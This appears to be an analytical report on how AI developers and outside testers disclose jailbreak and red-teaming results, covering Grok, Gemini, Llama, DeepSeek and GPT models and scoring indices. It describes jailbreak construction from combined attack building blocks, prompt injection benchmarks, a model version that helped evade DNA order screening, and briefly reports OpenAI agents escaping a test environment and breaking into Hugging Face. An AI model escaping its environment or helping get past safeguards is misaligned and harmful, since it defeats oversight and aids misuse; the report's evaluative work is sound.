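Two weeks is a short wait, and Google deserves some credit for using it to test further. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. Officials may therefore have known much more than the public. But if limited access doesn't count as release, a company can serve partners for months without reporting anything. This question came up again in late October, when Google gave its next model to cyber defenders first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and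 cyber defenders get it first*).

The delay could also be measured from an earlier point, the start of internal use. A Google executive told Mills that employees had been using Argon for difficult coding and research problems in recent weeks. Internal use carries some risk, particularly from a model that might misbehave as an agent, but it is a weaker reason for a public report on jailbreaks because the employer knows who the users are and can read the logs.

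### Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has seven pages before the references. xAI compiled thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, in six languages, and sent them to the model with and without jailbreaks. Another language model then judged whether Grok had refused. The card gives results for the API, through which businesses build their own products, and for the consumer version on the web.

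| Test | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | Does not apply |
| Harmful agent tasks answered (AgentHarm) | 0.14 | None given |
| Prompt injection success (AgentDojo) | 0.02 | None given |

These results look excellent, apart from the 14% on AgentHarm, a public benchmark of malicious tasks for AI agents. But xAI doesn't state which jailbreaks it used, how many there were, or where they came from. It says it added them to an existing list of requests, which sounds like a static test. It reports no attempts to adapt the attacks when they failed, and no human red-teaming of the safeguards.

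xAI also rounds to two decimal places. A rate of 0.00 can be anything below 0.5%, so if the set had 3,000 requests, Grok could have answered up to 14 of them. At a true rate of 0.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at a request could have up to a 33% chance of success on average. Since xAI gives only the rounded rates, readers can't tell whether the failures were scattered or concentrated on a few topics.

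The card gives no error rates for the grader. The grader can't have often mistaken refusals for harmful answers, because the reported rates are so close to zero, but it could have missed many harmful answers. If it caught only one in ten, it would have measured a true rate of 0.04 as 0.004, which rounds to 0.00. People could have ruled this out by checking a sample of the responses it marked as refusals.

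The AgentHarm figure is more obviously incomplete. xAI explains that the benchmark measures malicious tasks with and without jailbreaks, but reports only the result without them, in which Grok complied with about one in seven harmful tasks. The rate with jailbreaks would probably be higher, and it is the one that matters for judging the safeguards.

Grok's 2% rate on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, has a similar limitation. It is a single figure, reported without the number of attempts per scenario or any sign that the attacker adapted. Anthropic's rates for Fable 5.1 varied greatly with the task and the attacker, so 2% on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well Grok resists prompt injection in general.

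Much of Grok's protection comes from its system prompt, where xAI tells the model what to refuse and warns it about jailbreaks. xAI writes that the warning "greatly reduces" the success of attacks but doesn't report the success rate without it, so readers can't tell how much protection it adds. xAI also mentions filters that reject certain requests before the model answers, but doesn't state whether they were on during the jailbreak tests. The low success rates might therefore be due to the model, the filters or both.

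xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products, so outsiders can read the exact wording of a major safeguard and test it. With other developers, they often have to guess at the instructions. xAI also discloses what Grok 4 can do with its safeguards removed. On the text-only part of a virology test where xAI puts human experts at 22.1%, the API version scored 60% and the web version 71%. The Grok 4 model card mentions outside testing only of hacking skills, and doesn't name the tester.

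xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) uses the same three headings as before: abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. It is clearer about the API, where a fixed passage at the start of the system prompt reminds the model of xAI's safety policy, while filters screen what users send. xAI published the card on the same day as the model, which suggests that the six-week delay for Grok 4 was avoidable.

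An outside test of a later model illustrates how much the missing attack budget matters. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000, but it did break Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. This doesn't refute the 2025 figures for Grok 4, but a near-zero rate on a fixed list doesn't show whether a model is cheap or expensive to jailbreak.

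### Meta

Meta published less about Llama 4, its 2025 flagship, than Google did in the longer Gemini report. Nolan likened the Llama 4 card to Google's first, six-page card because both were short and lacked detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares how developers test for dangerous capabilities, found minimal detail and no quantitative results in Meta's account of its cyberattack tests, so readers had no figures with which to judge Meta's conclusion.

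Meta has published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its newer Muse Spark model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on a personal website, examines it alongside reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The essay proposes a useful test of whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader is left with "a summary of institutional judgement".

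The Llama 4 account of cyberattacks is inadequate because it has no measurements. In the Grok 4 card, xAI reports how often the model answers forbidden requests and describes the safeguards, but concludes that Grok 4 presents "a low risk for malicious use" without showing what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### Models that anyone can download

Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own computers. Most leading Chinese developers release models this way too.

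Suppose the newspaper gives away its crossword chatbot on a memory stick. The filter that blocks solutions runs on the newspaper's server, so it isn't on the stick. Staff no longer have logs to check for cheats. Nobody can ban a user, limit attempts, or fix a jailbreak in copies that people already have. The only safeguard left is the chatbot's training to refuse, and a user with some technical skill can retrain it to give answers.

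Refusal training still stops some people. Most users never retrain a model, and many use open models through a website or API, where the company running the service can add filters. But once one person removes the refusals and shares the altered copy, others only have to find it and run it.

A model's built-in safeguards can be weak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

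The last finding reveals the most about the developer's testing. Even a static test would have caught the problem if it had included that one public jailbreak. A report on DeepSeek's red-teaming would show whether it ran such a test and released the model anyway, or didn't run one.

Some Chinese institutions publish detailed risk assessments. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed AI models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, and AI research without human control. For each risk, the laboratory considered the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. This framework suits open-weight models well, because their developers no longer control the environment after release. But a general assessment of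 AI models can't replace a report on a particular model at its release.

A useful report on an open-weight model would start with what the model can do once it no longer refuses. xAI's virology result for Grok 4 is roughly this kind of evidence. Such a score describes what an attacker might get from a hosted model after beating its safeguards, or what anyone can get from an open-weight model after a little retraining. The developer should also compare the score with those of models that people can already download, since the release adds little danger if some of those are equally capable.

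The report would then treat retraining as an attack and state how many people worked on removing the refusals, for how long, and how much computing power they used. It would also say whether the model kept its skills afterwards and, if the developer had removed dangerous material from the training data, whether the testers could teach it back. A finding such as "two engineers removed the refusals in an afternoon" would be more informative than a jailbreak success rate. If the developer also offers the model through its own website, it should give separate results for that version, so that readers don't assume the downloadable version has the same filters.

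Delay also does more harm with open weights. During the 22 days in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card, Google could have added a filter or withdrawn the model if outsiders had found a serious problem. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Outside experts therefore need the report before the weights come out if they are to influence the decision to release them.

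## What do outside testers publish that the cards leave out?

Some organisations that test AI models publish their own reports. These can describe faults that the developer fixed before release, and they often compare rival companies' models using the same method, which system cards seldom do. But testers who need to see a model early depend on its developer for access, and the developer may also have a say in what they publish.

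The cards tend to describe outside testing briefly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that developers frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, say little about their methods, and sometimes don't name them. Brundage and colleagues accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, but they don't think this comes close to explaining all the gaps.

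OpenAI has since been more specific about some of its testers. Its GPT-6 Astra card has separate headings for the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which both tested the model's alignment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage on Sequitur Research, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could do alone. But the four firms that tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra are still anonymous.

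### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and SecureBio later published an unusually complete timeline of its work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access |
| October 30 | SecureBio sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
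| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model and publishes the card |
| December 2 | SecureBio publishes its results |

SecureBio received several versions of the model, all built on the same checkpoint. Some had the full safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. One had its biological classifiers switched off but could still refuse requests by itself, and a "railfree" version had neither protection. By comparing them, SecureBio could tell which layer was stopping a request, something it couldn't have learned by testing the finished product alone.

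The most important result came from a test of whether the model would help someone evade the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request with their classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio thought this could reduce the direct risk, but warned that the same help might also work for a harmful sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

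The versions with full safeguards blocked all these requests throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly to people who got past the classifiers. SecureBio says this could happen if an attacker jailbroke the classifiers or the developer switched them off for a trusted customer. Without them, the model was capable of doing harm. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the screening test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

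OpenAI fixed the problem within a week of hearing about it, which speaks well of both organisations. But the evidence that the fix worked is weaker than the evidence of the problem, because SecureBio measured the improvement on the same benchmark that had exposed it. OpenAI may have taught the model to refuse only this kind of request. A different test of biological misuse that OpenAI hadn't heard about would have been a better check.

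OpenAI had SecureBio's final report four days before publishing the card. SecureBio explains this fault much more fully than OpenAI explains the jailbreak regression in the card's overview, which may be a different problem. SecureBio identifies the version, the safeguard that was off, the task, and the refusal rate before and after the change.

A fault repaired 11 days before release is still evidence about the developer's testing, though a developer could reasonably leave it out of the main results because the released model no longer has it. Readers would want to know whether OpenAI's own tests had already caught the problem. If they hadn't, other faults that SecureBio doesn't look for may have reached the released model.

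What outside testers can check also depends heavily on when their access starts. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week, from April 2 to April 9. OpenAI took about a week to supply a corrected GPT-6.2 Astra, so a tester with one week of access could have found the fault but probably couldn't have tested the repair.

SecureBio's public report came out 15 days after the release. Until then, most readers had only OpenAI's account.

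### The cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) covers models that are already public. FAR.AI attacked them through the developers' APIs in June and July 2026, so it didn't have to wait for early access.

They first broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as role-play and encoded text. They adapted most of these from public sources. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

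The team also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they started with eight requests per area. An attack that worked on at least half of those moved on to 24 new requests, and one that worked on half of those moved on to the full 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that area.

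| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For cyber requests alone, finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $24, according to FAR.AI's summary.

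The headline result, a more than hundredfold difference in cost, compares estimated costs with a statistical lower bound. FAR.AI found jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini and estimated what each one cost. It found none for the other two models, and the $14,000 is the lower bound for those. The real cost could be far higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this type to find. Timm and colleagues tried other ways of estimating the costs, which changed the amounts but not the ranking.

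Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to a particular model. A developer that reported only the random search would have made its model look much safer than it is against an experienced attacker.

All 1,500 attacks were static, including any follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one requires a search against the live model, which would be too expensive to repeat across so many attacks and requests. This makes the leaderboard least informative about the two models that did best, because, as they acknowledge, adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress.

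The zeros also don't rule out a large number of working jailbreaks. No successes in 1,000 random draws puts the upper bound at about 0.3% of the possible combinations. With more than 100 million combinations, roughly 300,000 could still work. FAR.AI makes a similar general point, calling the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

### FAR.AI's grader

FAR.AI publishes its grader's error rates, which the developers' jailbreak results mostly lack. The grader counted an attempt as a success only if three automated evaluators, all running on a small OpenAI model, agreed. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses by hand and found that the grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

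Those misses matter because an attack has to score 75% to count as a universal jailbreak. If the same error rates held everywhere, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, and an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to average 75%. FAR.AI has probably undercounted the jailbreaks, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. The error rates won't carry over exactly, though, because the team balanced the Grok and Gemini samples between attempts the grader had passed and failed, and because a strong jailbreak may produce answers that are easier to recognise than average.

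The sample of 600 responses included only one of the four models in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other responses came from Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ideally, FAR.AI would also have checked some answers from the newer models. The omission is minor, and the report still discloses more about its grader than any of the 2026 cards does about its jailbreak tests.

The test conditions also differed slightly among the four models, but not in ways that could explain the gap. FAR.AI ran the first round of attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, and ran Grok and Gemini at high effort throughout. It expects more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference should have put the two best-performing models at a disadvantage. It also set a shorter length limit for Gemini's answers, which may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of them.

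### The leaderboard next to the cards

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than FAR.AI's. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that Sol refused only 5.8% of a set of biological jailbreak prompts, while FAR.AI found that none of its 1,500 attacks worked reliably on Sol in any area.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that OpenAI tested with its production safeguards off, while FAR.AI attacked the product customers use. The attacks also differed. If the safeguards explain most of the gap, Sol depends heavily on its classifiers, which readers couldn't have learned from either number alone.

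FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 agrees with the bug bounty result in Anthropic's June card. It also doesn't conflict with the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak, which had a narrower target than the range of requests FAR.AI tested.

FAR.AI also compared Grok 4.5 with the earlier Grok 4.3. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in the newer model, but the expert's attacks no longer produced any in biology. A customer can learn more from this comparison than from the near-zero rates in xAI's Grok 4 card.

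### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan, whose attacks appear in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards, also publishes its own results. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Topics include jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, prompt injection, and cheating by AI agents.

The tracker gives a 1.4% chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra on the chemical benchmark and a 2.9% chance on the biological one. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan has run each benchmark on 54 models, so readers can compare companies on the same tests rather than on tests each company chose for itself. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra in the same way could also measure the regression that OpenAI mentions but does not quantify.

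These headline rates are for one attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, the 2.9% rate could stay the same or rise to as much as 95%, so a headline rate for more attempts would be more useful.

Gray Swan keeps the benchmark prompts private so that they don't end up in training data. This is sensible, because a developer that trained on the prompts could get an excellent score without making its model much safer. But outsiders can't check the prompts for harmless requests, like the one about dating apps that Chouldechova and colleagues found in another test set. Gray Swan could let a few independent experts inspect the prompts in confidence and publish their verdict.

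The tracker gives more detail on its public competitions, which supply attacks for the benchmarks. In the latest one, from November 16 to 27, contestants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, or 2.8 breaks per 100 messages. The rate ranged from 0.3 per 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan also reports how many people succeeded, which developers' cards seldom do. Of 4,508 contestants, 1,179 (about a quarter) broke at least one model, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. So when a developer reports that several hundred people failed to break its model, readers also need to know how many of them had ever broken one.

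### What access decides

Most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user. Brundage and colleagues report that those who see a model before launch rarely get it more than a few weeks ahead, and sometimes have only days to test it. They may also face low limits on how many requests they can send, and the developer may update the model during the test, which can invalidate earlier results.

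The choice of version matters too. SecureBio could find the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI gave it a version with the classifiers off.

Information about the safeguards makes an attack more efficient. If the crossword chatbot displayed its filter's suspicion score for each message, the solver could see which changes brought her closer to an answer. Without the score, she would know only that the chatbot had refused again. Documentation would also help, because she could look for gaps in the safeguards' design instead of guessing how they work. OpenAI's special testing interface gave the four anonymous firms some of this information.

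A successful attack is harder to interpret when the testers had such help, because an ordinary attacker might not have managed it.

However, more access isn't always better. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would spoil a test of a developer's account controls. If a company has promised not to ban the testers, they can't find out how quickly it would ban a criminal.

Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. Brundage and colleagues cite the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which both tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Some government tests included access to the models' private reasoning and internal company documents. The two institutes found safety problems that the developers fixed before release.

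The UK institute has also published results in hours of work, the measure most often missing from the cards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) reported that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. These figures are a year old, but they illustrate why time is a useful measure. The institute jailbroke every system it tested, and reporting only that would have suggested no improvement, even though attacks on some models had come to take about 40 times as long.

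Continued access also matters, because safeguards can change after the card comes out. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regularly running the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most results stayed flat between October 6 and November 5, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%. That helps biologists, but it also means the refusal rate in a launch card might be out of date.

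### Who controls publication?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked under very different publication terms in the past year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its projects. The table compares them with FAR.AI's leaderboard.

| Project | Evidence | Developers' rights over the report |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Tests of public models | Saw an unredacted copy early and could offer factual corrections |
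| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | No right of approval |
| METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI | Six days of work in OpenAI's offices | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They described their methods and the limits on their access, and explained how much the redactions mattered. But OpenAI had such a broad right to redact that it could have removed almost any finding that depended on inside information, and readers had to trust it not to.

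METR had more freedom with the Frontier Risk Report because it could publish without approval, but some supporting context was still removed. The report discloses this without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell where something is missing.

Developers have good reasons to want to see a report before it is published. It might reveal a weakness they haven't fixed yet, or expose trade secrets or a third party's information. The testers may also have misunderstood a system they have worked with for only a few days. Developers also worry about legal claims and bad publicity, and a company that can't protect itself may decide not to invite testers.

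Most of these reasons justify a short delay or a narrow cut but don't require a veto. Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, under which the developer could remove sensitive or confidential material but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

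Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place, when, and for what purpose. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would bias the public record if companies used it mainly for bad results. It would still be better than secrecy, since readers would know that a report existed and could ask why they couldn't see it.

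A developer can influence the published record without editing any report, by choosing whom to invite and when. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members choose the times and depths of outside assessment that are most likely to produce useful results. This is reasonable, since testing unfinished safeguards can waste everybody's time. But Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect it to go well. Some laws now call for outside evaluation, but developers still often decide who does it and on what terms.

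Funding creates a similar problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessment organisations are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the companies they assess. Testers also need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, so even those it doesn't pay have a reason to soften a harsh conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy could pay instead, but they don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence about which would work best.

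Gray Swan is both a public critic of AI companies and a supplier to them. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". It is reassuring that the company's tracker has an independence policy and a public log of changes, and that it publishes poor scores for large developers that might be customers. It would also help if each model's report stated whether the developer had paid Gray Swan for any work on that model.

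SecureBio addresses part of the problem by disclosing how it worked. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio chose its own methods. In its full report, SecureBio also reviews the assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent outside testing from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. SecureBio says that in every assessment it follows published principles that build on this standard.

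Researchers who test public models without an invitation avoid most of these constraints, but they have less protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that such researchers have no safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find to companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has direct experience of the problem and an interest in solving it. Charnock and colleagues favour a contractual promise not to sue evaluators who stay within agreed limits, but a researcher with no contract would need the developer to make that promise publicly.

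## How have reviewers scored the reports?

Since 2025, researchers and campaigners have scored AI developers' safety reports in several ways and found large gaps each time. But none of these scores measures how well a report describes adaptive testing. Most concern benchmarks or company policy, so a developer could score well with an empty red-teaming section.

### Access, selection and pay

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025. Developers wrote 13 of them, and outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute wrote the other seven. Each report could get up to 2 points on each of nine components, with 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86.

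The reports scored highest for describing the tests' limitations (1.30) and what the tests covered (1.25). They scored lowest for describing who had selected and paid the evaluators (0.15) and what access and resources the evaluators had (0.35). Access and resources include time, computing power and whether the safeguards were on, so this component is the closest to the attack budget of an adaptive test. Seven reports gave minimal information about it, and the other 13 gave none.

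Outside testers were hardly more open than developers. Three of their seven reports gave some information about access, compared with four of the developers' 13. None of the seven covered selection or pay. Three of the developers' reports did, but they mostly described how the company had hired people for human comparison tests, not how it had chosen the evaluators.

A company's score also depended heavily on which document the researchers picked. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 averaged 1.44, the highest in the sample, while its card for Gemma 2, an open-weight model, averaged 0.56. Both are dated December 2024. Reports from DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral shared the lowest average, 0.22.

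Staufer and colleagues gave one set of scores to each report as a whole. A developer could therefore earn the point for access by describing the conditions of a biology test, even if it didn't say who had tried to jailbreak the model or for how long.

### Chemical and biological benchmarks

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looks at fewer reports in more detail. It compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the reporting standard that all three researchers had helped to write. Of STREAM's 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any report.

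The figure of 16 overstates how well any one report did, because it combines the best parts of all three. For one biology test, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and for another it met eight of 22. Claude Opus 4's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's at most five of 19. The researchers chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

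Some of the missing details would have changed how readers understood the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it outperformed, so readers couldn't tell how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio later required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI can't be blamed for not using SecureBio's recommended format, which came out after the o3 report, but the example shows how a test that is too easy can hide a difference between models. Static jailbreak sets can hide differences in the same way.

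None of the three reports contained an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last would be particularly useful in a red-teaming section, because readers should know what attackers would have had to achieve for the developer to conclude that its safeguards were not strong enough for release. Anthropic's June prediction about how long its classifiers would survive was a step in this direction.

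The scoring procedure was careful. For most tests, two researchers scored each criterion separately, then worked with the third to settle disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. But the comparison excludes red-teaming because STREAM doesn't yet cover it, so a report could meet all 23 criteria without mentioning any jailbreak attempts.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than documents. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew about. The experts could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, and the institute then averaged their grades on a scale where an A+ is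 worth 4.3.

One of the six areas, risk assessment, includes an indicator for dangerous-capability evaluations and another for elicitation. Elicitation means using techniques such as extra attempts, better tools or further training to find out what a model can do at its best.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Elicitation methods disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Longer reasoning, repeated trials, tools, versions trained not to refuse |
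| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Repeated trials, tools, versions that refuse less |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Longer reasoning, tools, conversations over several messages |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Repeated trials, tools, versions that refuse less |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | None |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | Versions without safeguards |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | None |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | None |

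Small differences in these grades mean little, since the institute gives OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The gap between the top four companies and the rest is more informative. The grading sheets list no dangerous-capability evaluations for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's or Mistral's current models in any of five risk areas, from biological weapons to manipulation.

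Elicitation and adaptive testing are both searches whose results depend on effort. Meta reported its model's success on a set of hacking challenges at different numbers of attempts, from one to 30, and allowed up to 100 submitted answers per challenge. Jailbreak results would be much easier to interpret if developers routinely gave this much detail. But capability testers usually want a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which leaves few safeguards to break. A company could therefore explain its elicitation fully without disclosing anything about jailbreaks.

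The word "red-teaming" can also be misleading in the grading sheets. Anthropic gets credit there for red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.7 by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, but those experts judged how much the model could help with a weapon, not how easily an attacker could get past its classifiers.

The panel found important evidence missing. No company had tested the model under review in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the AI's help. Almost none had commissioned a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. The reviewers also worried that companies such as OpenAI and Google pay some of their outside testers.

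Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use after release. Its average reportedly fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

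The averages don't show how much of the 18-point fall comes from the new indicators. The best check would be to compare only the companies in both editions, using only the indicators that stayed the same. Even a fall on that measure might have nothing to do with red-teaming, since a company that stopped describing its training data would lose points however well it reported its jailbreak tests.

### A hundred thousand benchmark results

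*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used software to check a collection of 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

Developers disclosed less than third parties did. The collection had results from both for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the third parties disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none.

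A second headline figure is less reliable. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. The software takes much of this documentation from automatically generated benchmark cards, and it had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card, in which case its low score partly reflects the software's coverage. Another checklist field was empty for every benchmark because it depends on developers volunteering the information to the new system.

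Few results had been checked independently, as 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, those results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of those differences will be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, and others to different settings. A reader who has only the developer's figure should still expect that another tester might get a noticeably different one.

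Safety benchmarks did better, with the developer as the only source for 0.8% of results, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents. However, the software collects results mainly from leaderboards and standard testing tools, so it would usually miss a red-teaming campaign described in a system card. There could be many independent results on fixed lists of harmful requests and still no public evidence about persistent attackers.

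### The cost of an empty red-teaming section

If a developer met every other standard in these reviews, having no outside testers, no bug bounty and nothing in its red-teaming section would barely lower its scores.

| Review | Part closest to adaptive testing | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | Access and resources, one of nine components | None, if the report gives these for its other tests |
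| Reed and colleagues | None | None |
| Future of Life Institute | Outside testing before release and bug bounties, two of 37 indicators | About a twentieth of the total |
| Reuel and colleagues | None | None |

The estimate for the index assumes that reviewers weigh the six risk-assessment indicators equally. A company that failed two of them would then lose a third of the points for that area, or an eighteenth of the points overall. That is at most 0.24 points on the institute's scale, slightly less than the gap between OpenAI's and Google's scores. A reviewer who cared a lot about jailbreaks could deduct more.

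The index also has one indicator for whether a company answered the institute's own survey and another for whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It has the same number of indicators for outside testing and bug bounties. Asking about the survey and the statement may be reasonable, but the answers don't help a reader judge whether a company's safeguards work.

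eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly warns that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform. A buyer choosing between two models could use the index to find out which company has better policies, but would need attack results to compare the models.

### Counting pages

In July 2026, Andy Jones counted 319 pages in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, 77 in OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and 26 in Google's for Gemini 3. By page count, Anthropic disclosed about four times as much as OpenAI and twelve times as much as Google.

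Page counts have some value. A 26-page report can't hold the contents of a 319-page one, and Anthropic's card shows that a developer can publish hundreds of pages on release day. This is a good reason to doubt any competitor's claim that a fuller report would be impractical.

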